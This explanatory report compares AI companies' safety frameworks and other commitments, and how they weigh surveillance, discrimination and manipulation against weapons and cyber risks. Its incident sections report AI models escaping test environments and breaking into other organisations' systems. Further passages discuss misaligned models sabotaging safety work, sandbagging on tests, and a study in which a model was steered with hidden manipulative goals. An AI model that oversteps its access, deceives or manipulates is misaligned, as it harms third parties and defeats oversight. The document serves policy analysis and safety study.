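# How AI companies' safety commitments weigh social and civil-liberties harms against technical risks

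## What do AI companies promise, and which harms are at issue?

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publish promises about the harm their systems might do. Some concern disasters, such as a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, or one that its developer can no longer control. Others concern harms to particular people, such as a job applicant whom a screening tool rejects because of her race, or a protester whom police use software to identify in a crowd. Companies spread these promises over at least seven kinds of document, and the legal weight of a promise depends heavily on which document it appears in.

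### The documents and their legal force

The most formal commitment is the frontier safety framework, a company's published procedure for finding and limiting the most severe risks of its strongest models. Anthropic issued the first in September 2023. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve companies with such a framework. Nine of the twelve use capability thresholds, levels of model ability that require stronger safeguards. If a model reaches a threshold in testing, the company adds protections before release or holds the release back.

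Anthropic can change its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, without the agreement of any regulator or customer. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have a say in who sits on the board. Anthropic has issued nine versions in under three years, and the changes can be substantial. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, the first version promised that Anthropic would stop developing and deploying models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of risk.

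In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry ought to do. It declines to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone, arguing that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will determine the pace of development. It kept a narrower promise to delay work as needed when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The argument for the change may well be right, but the people who had relied on the 2023 promise had no vote on it.

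Anthropic calls the policy voluntary, but California law has given such frameworks some legal force since 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, requires the largest developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and its justification within 30 days, but does not need permission. *California § 22757.15* (2025) sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a developer that breaks its own framework, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. Amendments to the bill had lowered that maximum from $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

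The law lists ten topics that a framework must address, from thresholds for catastrophic risk to the security of model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), but privacy and discrimination are not among them. Any legal backing for a promise about bias has to come from discrimination or consumer law. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its own plain sense, to mean the most severe potential harms from advanced AI. The company deals with the statutory definition in separate compliance documents, and the penalty applies most clearly to those.

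Usage policies, by contrast, are rules on what customers may do with a company's models. Anthropic says it addresses concerns other than catastrophe through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. The company writes the rules, requires customers to accept them as a condition of service, and can revise them, subject to whatever notice its terms promise. It also enforces them and can block a request or close an account. A person whom a customer harasses with the model's help is not a party to those terms and ordinarily cannot invoke them.

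A behaviour document is a company's published statement of how its model should act. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic has a constitution for its model, Claude. The company trains the model to follow the document and can rewrite it at any time. It is not obvious what would count as a breach, since a model can depart from the document without anyone at the company deciding that it should. As an internal check, Anthropic plans to log all its critical AI development and have AI search the logs for several kinds of problems, including training that is inconsistent with the constitution. Outsiders can compare the model's answers with the published text and complain if they differ.

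A company tells users in its privacy terms what data it collects, how long it keeps the data and how it uses it. The company writes and revises these terms too, but privacy statutes such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation set minimum requirements for them, and a regulator can act on a breach of the statute even if the terms permit the conduct.

A contract with a large customer, such as a defence ministry, is the only one of these documents that the company normally cannot change alone. Both sides negotiate it, and either can go to court over it. But the text is often secret, and the people the customer monitors with the model have no part in it. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the scaling policy, so this review is a check on catastrophic risk.

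Some companies also have a human rights policy, a general statement that they will respect internationally recognised rights. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), the main international standard, call for the company's most senior level to approve the policy and for procedures to put it into practice. The Principles create no new obligations in international law, so a company that ignores its own policy answers mostly to investors, staff and public opinion, unless a national law covers the same conduct.

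AI companies have also made pledges to governments. On 29 September 2026, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). The companies agreed to four layers of control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*: internal controls on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee. The accord is not legally enforceable, the Hindustan Times reported in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

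The accord is at least public, which matters because people can hardly hold a company to terms they have never seen. Earlier that month, in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), policy advocates urged the president to publish a different voluntary framework, under which the federal government reviews frontier systems.

### Technical risk, social harm and civil liberties

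In this report, technical risks are those defined by what a model can do or how it behaves: help with weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated AI research. For example, a model reaches one of Anthropic's thresholds when it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

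Social harm is damage to people's standing, opportunities or shared institutions. A lender does social harm if its AI system marks down applicants from one ethnic group, even when the underlying model works as its developer intended. Civil liberties are protections of the individual against power, chiefly state power: privacy, free expression, association and due process. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), a UN guide to the Principles, gives an example that doesn't involve AI, in which an internet company gives data about its users to a government that uses it to trace and prosecute dissidents.

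These categories overlap, sometimes heavily. A biological attack would kill people, close schools and damage trust in public authorities, so it is also a harm to society. Companies class it as a technical risk because they assess it by measuring what the model can do. Surveillance is a legal and political issue that also depends on model capability. For example, a state might hold millions of hours of recorded phone calls, but most callers have been protected because people had to do the listening. A model that transcribes, translates and summarises speech cheaply removes that protection, and companies could set a capability threshold for it much as they do for weapons.

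Companies and researchers draw the line between social harms and technical risks in different places. NVIDIA's framework includes unlawful discrimination at scale, and Cohere's includes outputs that lead to illegal discrimination, as METR found. Anthropic's threshold for automated research refers to rapid disruption of the global balance of power, which is a political harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries, instead sorts risks by their source: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The 2026 edition was narrowed to risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves out bias, privacy, environmental impacts and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered, partly because other bodies assess broader concerns of that kind, but it still covers social harms related to the labour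 market and human autonomy.

### Who does the harm

Who causes the harm also matters, because most of the documents cover only some of the actors. The company itself may keep users' conversations longer than it promised. A customer may build a discriminatory hiring tool. A state may buy access to a model and use it against its own residents, or it may compel the company to hand over data, which a usage policy does little to prevent.

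A model may also do damage that nobody intended. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation.

The Guiding Principles sort such cases by whether the company causes a harm, contributes to it, or is only directly linked to it through a business relationship. A company that causes or contributes to a harm should stop doing so and help repair the damage. A company that is only linked to the harm should use its leverage, meaning its ability to change the other party's conduct. If it has no leverage and cannot get any, it should consider ending the relationship.

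If a police customer misused a model, the AI company would presumably argue that it was only linked to the harm. Critics would reply that the company contributed to it, and they would have the stronger argument if the company had adapted the model for that use. The Principles date from 2011 and were not written with autonomous models in mind. They count a company's omissions among its activities, so responsibility for harm by a model most naturally falls on whoever built or runs it, but this extends the text.

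### How human rights due diligence ranks harms

The Guiding Principles prescribe human rights due diligence as the process for finding, preventing and remedying a company's effects on human rights. The company assesses actual and possible harms, consulting the people who might suffer them. It then acts on its findings, tracks whether its response works and reports on that response. If it cannot address every harm at once, it starts with the most severe. Severity depends on scale (how grave the harm is), scope (how many people it affects) and remediability (how far the victims can be restored to a position equivalent to their earlier one). A harm can count as severe on one of these criteria alone, according to the United Nations guide, and a low probability does not by itself justify giving a severe harm lower priority.

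A catastrophe threshold ranks harms differently from the UN tests. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53*, the law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If a model matches a journalist's anonymous articles to her signed ones and a government then jails her for ten years, the case falls far below that threshold because it harms one person and damages no property. It is severe under the UN tests because the harm is grave and nobody can give her back the ten years. Ten thousand wrongly refused loans would also fall outside California's definition, but the UN tests would count their number under scope.

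Weapons still rank high on the UN list, since an engineered pandemic would be grave, widespread and irreversible. It would come at or near the top under either method. The methods differ in how they treat less severe harms. Under the UN method, severity is relative to the company's other effects on people, so there is always a next harm to address. Under the threshold method, a company can stop once it finds that none of its models has crossed a threshold.

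In its scaling policy, Anthropic aims for the benefits of its models to outweigh their downsides for the world as a whole. Under the UN guide, however, a company cannot use a benefit in one area to offset a failure to respect human rights in another.

### Which document usually covers which harm

The division of labour below is the common one. Individual companies depart from it, as NVIDIA and Cohere do on discrimination.

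| Document | Harms it usually covers | Whose conduct it governs |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety framework | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated AI research | The company, when it develops and releases models |
| Usage policy | Fraud, harassment, discrimination, election interference, abusive surveillance | Customers |
| Behaviour document | Manipulative or biased answers, help with harmful requests | The model |
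| Privacy terms | Collection, storage and reuse of personal data | The company |
| Human rights policy | In principle every recognised right; for technology companies, often privacy and expression | The company and its business partners |
| Customer contract | Uses specific to one customer, including surveillance by a state | Both parties |
| Pledge to a government | In the 2026 White House accord, cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended hacking by models | The companies that sign |

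## Which harms do the companies' frontier safety frameworks cover?

The largest AI developers' frontier safety frameworks focus on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research and loss of human control, though the list varies by company. Google also includes harmful manipulation, the use of a model to change what people believe or do by bypassing their judgement. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have no threshold for surveillance, loss of privacy or discrimination, but NVIDIA and Cohere do list discrimination.

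### The risk domains

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) because the document no longer fitted the systems the company was building, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). Two weeks later OpenAI was still classifying models under the 2025 version. The other companies' entries below also date from 2025.

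| Company | Framework | Risk domains |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, both known and novel; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research, above all AI research |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; automated AI research and misalignment |
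| Meta | Frontier AI Framework (2025) | Chemical and biological weapons; cyberattacks |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework (2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework (2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework (2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research |
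| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment (2025) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; persuasion and manipulation; unlawful discrimination at scale |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework (2025) | Cybercrime; child sexual exploitation; illegal discrimination; insecure code |

A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic is concerned that a misaligned model with wide access to sensitive systems, most likely inside an AI company, could sabotage safety work or the training of its successors, making a later catastrophe more likely.

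Surprisingly, Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, and its weapons thresholds leave out nuclear and radiological devices. In 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons off its main list and into its Research Categories, areas where it develops threat models and tests but has no capability thresholds yet. It did so because a bomb-maker needs classified expertise and fissile material, and because OpenAI can't fully study the risk outside a classified setting. A nuclear explosion could kill more people than most of the events on these lists, so companies clearly don't decide which harms get thresholds by size alone.

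In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices align with California's law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI includes manipulation in this document, which it wrote with regulators in mind, but not in the Preparedness Framework, which it still calls the foundation of its approach.

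### From threat model to approval

Most of these companies follow a broadly similar procedure. OpenAI's handling of the risk of biological weapons is a good example because the company has described each step publicly in some detail.

Staff begin with a threat model, a description of how someone could use an AI model's abilities to cause a disaster. In one threat model, a person with basic technical training uses the AI to make a known biological agent and then carries out an attack.

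They then set thresholds. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it gives that person meaningful help beyond what 2021 tools could provide. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if, once connected to laboratory equipment, it can make a biological threat without human intervention.

OpenAI then tests the model on five stages of an attack, from the first idea to the release of the agent, with questions on topics such as troubleshooting laboratory work. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, to find out what a determined attacker could extract. They start with automated tests, for which OpenAI has chosen in advance the scores that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold. If the results leave doubt, the company can commission laboratory studies or expert attacks on the model. It treats any one result as a lower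 bound on what the model can do, because users tend to find better ways of using a model after its release.

If the model has reached the High level, OpenAI's staff list the ways the harm could happen in the planned release, choose safeguards for each and decide how to measure whether the safeguards work. They might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor accounts for misuse, or give the full capability only to users they trust. An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and recommends whether to release the model, and OpenAI's leadership decides. At the Critical level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

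Google sets an "alert threshold" slightly below each of its main capability levels, so that a model doesn't pass the level between two rounds of testing. Its Critical Capability Levels cover severe harm, while the Tracked Capability Levels it introduced in April 2026 cover harm that is significant but not severe. So far Google has applied the tracked levels to weapons and misalignment, and it says it may add others.

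Anthropic relies less on fixed tests and says it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report. In it, the company presents the evidence on capabilities and safeguards, judges the remaining risk and explains whether the benefits justify it. This approach lets Anthropic adopt better tests as they appear, but makes it harder for outsiders to prove that it has misjudged a threshold.

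All three companies also take their competitors' behavior into account. Google may accept more risk from a model if other public models are similarly capable and have weaker protections. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI says so publicly, doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk and remains more protective than the rival. Anthropic can justify going ahead partly by comparing its own risk with the risk other developers' models already pose, though its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must then approve the Risk Report.

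### Two thresholds that companies have reached

OpenAI first used its Critical level in practice in 2026. In August, the company had early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach that level for cybersecurity, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that it did. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

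The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development at that point until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had also written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that point. But it announced the rewrite only after the early evidence about Astra had come in. Constantin reported that OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by reward) for models it meant to deploy, and put its largest training run on hold.

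A second event had added to the pressure in July, when an unreleased OpenAI model under testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because, its chief scientist said, the company had underestimated what it could do. The new monitoring samples every token, or word fragment, that the model processes, and adds roughly 20% to the computing cost. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before outside release. The company said it had held back one version, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

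OpenAI accepted delays and using a fifth more computing power because of a harm that its framework lists. Those are large concessions for a company in a race, which suggests that it matters a good deal whether a harm is on the list.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is unusual because it concerns the pace of AI progress as well as a model's abilities. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers for at most five times what those employees cost. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the doubling and progress seems likely to accelerate further.

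Doubling the speed of progress here means making two normal years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. Because progress compounds, two such years bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. A company moving at double speed would therefore gain a factor of 81 in one year, not the 18 that comes from doubling the annual factor. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling its researchers' productivity, because twice the research input doesn't necessarily produce progress at twice the rate.

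In August 2026 Anthropic reported that leading indicators showed less than a twofold acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR put the figure implied by the unpublished version of the report at 1.97, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had seen in current models.

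Anthropic doesn't have to stop solely because a model meets the threshold. The company plans ambitious security research and closer checks on its models' behaviour, and it must get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers such a model.

Anthropic reworded this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, and concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It kept the threshold anyway, presumably because it thinks the danger is grave enough to justify an awkward measurement. Google similarly has a threshold for harmful manipulation, though it calls the threshold exploratory and the research "nascent". Difficulty of measurement therefore can't fully explain why a company would leave out privacy or discrimination.

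### How much harm counts

OpenAI is the most precise of the three about the harm it wants to prevent. It calls a harm "severe" if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. California's threshold for catastrophic risk is far lower, at more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A cyberattack that killed 300 hospital patients would meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's.

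The dollar figures aren't directly comparable, since OpenAI counts economic damage and California counts property damage. OpenAI's wording could include income that people lose through discrimination, but its figure would be very hard to reach that way. If 10,000 people were wrongly refused loans and each lost $20,000, the total would be $200 million. That is a thousandth of $200 billion, the least that "hundreds of billions" could mean.

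Some of the most serious harms to civil liberties count for little on either scale. If a government jailed 50,000 of its critics without killing or physically injuring them, the total harm under OpenAI's definition would probably be small, because the definition has no unit for years in prison, self-censorship out of fear, or an election that the opposition couldn't contest.

Anthropic gives no figure for catastrophic risk. Its examples are existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems", which could plausibly include the collapse of democratic government in several large countries. But the company acts on its thresholds, and none of them directly concerns political repression. Anthropic comes closer to a number in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, where it has in mind events at least as bad as the COVID-19 pandemic.

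Google refers to "severe" and "significant" harm without quantifying either. Meta's 2025 framework refers to catastrophic outcomes, meaning large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible harm to humanity. Terms this vague let a company choose whether to include a new kind of harm.

### A test case: a profile of every resident

OpenAI has published the criteria it uses to choose its main risk areas, called Tracked Categories, and these can be applied to a harm the company doesn't track. Suppose a model could combine a country's scattered records on 40 million people, including tax files, number-plate readings, purchases and old social media posts, into a profile of each resident, despite misspelled names and outdated addresses. A police ministry could then ask which teachers in a particular city had attended a protest and were behind on their rent. OpenAI would track this capability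 only if it created a risk that was plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable.

The risk meets the "plausible" criterion, which requires OpenAI to identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm, as the company defines the term. A government could use the profiles to find members of a minority and then send police or militias to kill them. During the Second World War, German occupiers used Dutch population registers, which recorded religion, to find and deport Jewish residents.

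A model's ability to link personal records meets the measurability criterion. Researchers could create records for a fictional town of 10,000 people, spread them across a dozen databases, and count how many the model matches to the right person and how many to the wrong one. The score wouldn't predict what a government would do with the profiles, but OpenAI accepts tests of laboratory troubleshooting as evidence even though they don't predict who will attempt a biological attack.

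It is arguable whether universal profiling meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm. One plausible threat model with thousands of deaths is enough, and mass persecution would qualify if OpenAI regards the mass killing as a realistic threat rather than too remote from the capability. The more likely results are that people stop going to meetings, lose jobs or go to prison for what they have written. These fall short of the definition even if all 40 million residents live in fear of them.

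Whether this harm is **net new** is arguable. The test is whether the same actor could have achieved the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021. A rich state with thousands of analysts could have built much of this system by then, and the German occupiers worked from paper. A small city's police force couldn't have come close, but it is also much less likely to kill thousands of people, and OpenAI needs a single threat model that meets all five criteria. The states most capable of severe harm tend to need the model least. The best candidate is probably a poor, repressive state with a secret police but too few analysts to watch everyone.

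On the plainest reading, the harm does not meet the **"instantaneous or irremediable"** criterion. Nobody has died on the day the ministry finishes the profiles. A court could still order the ministry to delete them, parliament could forbid their use, or voters could remove the government, whereas nobody can recall a contagious pathogen. But a ministry with a file on every judge, journalist and opposition candidate may be able to block all of these remedies, and in some countries it surely would. Whether the harm is irremediable therefore depends heavily on the country, and OpenAI would have to decide which kind of country to plan for.

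OpenAI has applied this last criterion more loosely elsewhere. It tracks AI self-improvement, although faster AI research does not immediately kill anyone. It argues that a rapid and hard-to-follow acceleration could outpace human oversight, and it calls this risk "potentially irremediable". If a potentially irremediable harm qualifies there, it is hard to see why a capability that could help a government disable the institutions that restrain it should not. OpenAI could reply that an AI beyond human control would endanger every country at once, while surveillance by one state leaves other states free. That is a good reason to rank self-improvement above surveillance, but a weaker reason to leave surveillance out altogether.

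OpenAI can also put a capability in its Research Categories if it fails some of the five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. The company would then develop the threat model and work on a rigorous test. None of the five current Research Categories concerns surveillance. They cover long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests, autonomous replication, the undermining of safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons.

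### The exceptions

The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that only a minority of frameworks, including NVIDIA's and Cohere's, cover discrimination at scale or child sexual exploitation.

NVIDIA lists unlawful discrimination at scale alongside cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation. By specifying "at scale", NVIDIA partly keeps the usual focus on large harms. A biased hiring tool at one firm would probably not qualify, but a widely used model that marked down applicants from one ethnic group at thousands of firms probably would.

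Cohere departs further from the usual approach. It considers malicious uses, such as cybercrime and child sexual exploitation, and also unintended harm from ordinary use, such as computer code with security holes or an output that leads to illegal discrimination. This list makes sense for a company that sells mainly to businesses, because a bank that uses Cohere's model to assess loans could soon run into either of these unintended harms but is unlikely ever to deal with a biological weapon.

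Listing discrimination as a risk does not automatically make people safer from discrimination by these two companies' models. A biological threshold constrains a developer because the developer has said in advance what finding would make it add safeguards or delay a release. The listing is mostly a statement of concern unless the company does the same for discrimination, for example by naming the gap in error rates between ethnic groups at which it would withhold a model.

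One of Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry addresses a civil-liberties problem, unchecked private power. Anthropic says that at the automated-research threshold, developers should be able to show that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access could not use the models to cause catastrophic harm. This would probably require controls that stop employees, including the chief executive, from getting around an internal usage policy. This is a fairly bold proposal for a company, but it covers only catastrophic harm, and Anthropic doesn't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

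### Why the companies keep the scope narrow

The companies mainly argue that a narrow scope keeps attention on the most severe risks. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that these risks get attention in proportion to their size, and *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. Anthropic wants to limit its policy to its central measures against the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. Google likewise says its other responsibility practices address the risks outside its framework. It chose its four domains because early research suggested that severe or significant risks were most likely to arise there, and it says it continues to look for others.

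This argument has considerable merit. The procedure takes a lot of expert time and computing power, as the monitoring of Astra showed, and a company that applied all of it to every possible harm would soon run short of both. Staff who had to review hundreds of minor findings might also miss a serious one. But the argument only supports keeping the list short, not any particular choice of harms, and a company could add mass surveillance and still have fewer than ten entries.

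When OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025, it also said that persuasion did not fit its criteria and that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards and laws for showing where AI-generated content comes from. Surveillance also needs solutions that a developer can't provide alone, such as privacy laws. But so do biological and cyber risks, since a developer can't secure a country's laboratories or hospitals. OpenAI's own plans for those risks include work on public policy, pandemic preparedness and cyberdefence alongside the safeguards on its models.

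The criterion about instantaneous or irremediable harm suggests what may be the best argument for a narrow scope, though OpenAI doesn't state it. A company can release a model, monitor its effects and correct harms that build up slowly, but it has to prevent sudden harms before release, and a threshold is a sensible way to do that. Correction after release works well for a chatbot that gives women worse career advice, because researchers can detect the pattern and the developer can retrain the model. It works much less well when a security service uses the model in secret, because the developer may not learn of the harm and the people under surveillance may never find out which model was involved.

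## Why is manipulation sometimes treated as a severe risk and sometimes not?

OpenAI began tracking persuasion in December 2023, under the same procedure as biological weapons, but dropped it in April 2025. In September 2025, Google reached the opposite conclusion about much the same harm and added a threshold for harmful manipulation. OpenAI brought persuasion back in May 2026 in its Frontier Governance Framework. Of the other companies compared above, only NVIDIA lists manipulation in its framework.

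### OpenAI's persuasion scale

In its first Preparedness Framework, OpenAI (2023) tracked persuasion alongside cyberattacks, weapons and model autonomy. The category covered the risk that a model's text or conversation would convince people to change their beliefs or act on them. OpenAI was mainly worried that models would make persuasion much cheaper. Strong persuasion, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, usually takes a lot of human effort, but a model could produce anything up to its own level of persuasiveness for almost nothing.

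| Level | What the model can produce | Why OpenAI drew the line there |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Content about as persuasive as a low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little impact |
| Medium | Content about as persuasive as typical human writing, such as a reputable newspaper's op-ed, or a conversation with an ordinary person | It would help biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns and typical scams |
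| High | Content as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | It could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Content that can make almost anyone "take action on a belief that goes against their natural interest" | It would be a weapon for controlling states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or below with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it scored High or below. OpenAI would therefore have had to hold back a model persuasive enough to score above Medium.

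The upper levels of OpenAI's scale would have been hard to test. Researchers can compare how a model's op-ed and a columnist's affect a few hundred readers, but they can't run a similar test with a country-wide change agent, because such people are rare and work through parties, television and years of reputation. OpenAI called its levels speculative.

### The removal and its critics

In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and did not keep it even as a Research Category. It assigned the risk to its Model Spec, restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including influence operations (coordinated campaigns to sway public opinion). Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company would no longer assess models for this risk before release. None of the three replacements includes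 a score at which OpenAI would hold a model back. OpenAI could therefore release a model that wrote propaganda twice as effective as its predecessor's, and then look for accounts that abused it.

OpenAI called for society-wide solutions to persuasion and said that it did not fit the company's criteria, but did not say which criterion it failed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, concluded that only the requirement of instantaneous or irremediable harm could explain the decision. He accepts that requirement for harms that people can correct once they have started, but objects that persuasion can prevent that correction, because a model able to convince almost anyone of anything could also convince them that nothing was wrong. He doubts that society could cope with a model at the old Critical level of persuasion.

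This is a strong argument against removing the highest level of the scale. It is much weaker when applied to a model that writes as well as an average columnist, because readers can still hear the other side and change their minds.

Shyam Krishna, who leads AI policy research at RAND Europe, was more cautious. He told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or covering it under its existing rules for models and users. He added that AI's persuasive power in politics is "still a contested issue". Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics at the Brookings Institution, objected that the decision ignores context, because persuasion may be existentially dangerous to children, to people who know little about AI, or in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies would downgrade risks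 just as their systems came close to posing them.

An AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI, speaking anonymously, said he thought it reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through terms of service, since the risk is hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than a chemical attack. It is ambiguous because persuasion can also do good. Goldman and Kahn mention research from Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories, and a model that is good at this would presumably also be good at spreading them. But finding security flaws is similarly ambiguous, since it helps defenders as well as attackers, and OpenAI still tracks cyberattacks.

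### Google's threshold

In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced Google's Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" by interacting with people in situations Google has identified as high-stakes, and if this would reasonably result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. The level concerns misuse, where someone deliberately uses the model to manipulate other people. Before releasing a model that had reached this level, Google would need a safety case, a reasoned argument that its safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

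Google also recommends that developers protect such a model's weights from theft with the same level of security as for its weapons and cyberattack thresholds. It argues against costlier security because manipulation does its harm more slowly and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse. If Mowshowitz is right, OpenAI used similar reasoning to leave persuasion out altogether. Google's approach seems more sensible, because a company with reason to spend less on preventing a slow harm can still write down the point at which it would act.

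### Testing manipulation on 10,101 people

In March 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind published a large test of Gemini 3 Pro, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026). They distinguish manipulation, which might exploit a bias or misrepresent the facts, from rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that the other person can examine.

Nine studies on public policy, finance and health involved 3,749 people in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and then rated it again. In one policy task, they considered whether local police should be allowed to use live facial recognition in public places. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in health they chose between two food supplements.

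Participants could then act on their view by signing a petition or asking to speak to an adviser, and by putting some of a small cash bonus into a donation, an investment or a trial of the supplement. The researchers had invented the charities, funds and supplements, and told participants so afterwards.

The researchers assigned about a third of the participants to each of three conditions:

- **Explicit steering:** the model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for facial recognition, and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
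- **Non-explicit steering:** the model had the hidden goal but no list of tactics, and had instructions not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.
- **Control:** participants read cards that favoured one side and never talked to a model.

All three groups got one-sided information, so the experiment measures what a conversation with the model adds to slanted reading matter.

Akbulut and colleagues measured efficacy, meaning how often people changed their beliefs or acted, separately from propensity, meaning how often the model used manipulative tactics, whether or not they worked. They reported efficacy as an odds ratio. In finance, for example, 316 people who talked to the explicitly steered model moved at least halfway from their starting position towards full commitment to the fund they already preferred, and 328 did not, so the odds were 316 ÷ 328, or 0.96. For people who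 read the cards instead, the odds were 99 ÷ 489, or 0.20. The odds ratio is 0.96 ÷ 0.20, or about 4.8. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model and the cards worked equally well.

| Outcome | Steering | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened an existing belief | Explicit | 1.46 | 4.76 | 1.04 (n.s.) |
| | Non-explicit | 1.39 | 3.53 | 0.73 |
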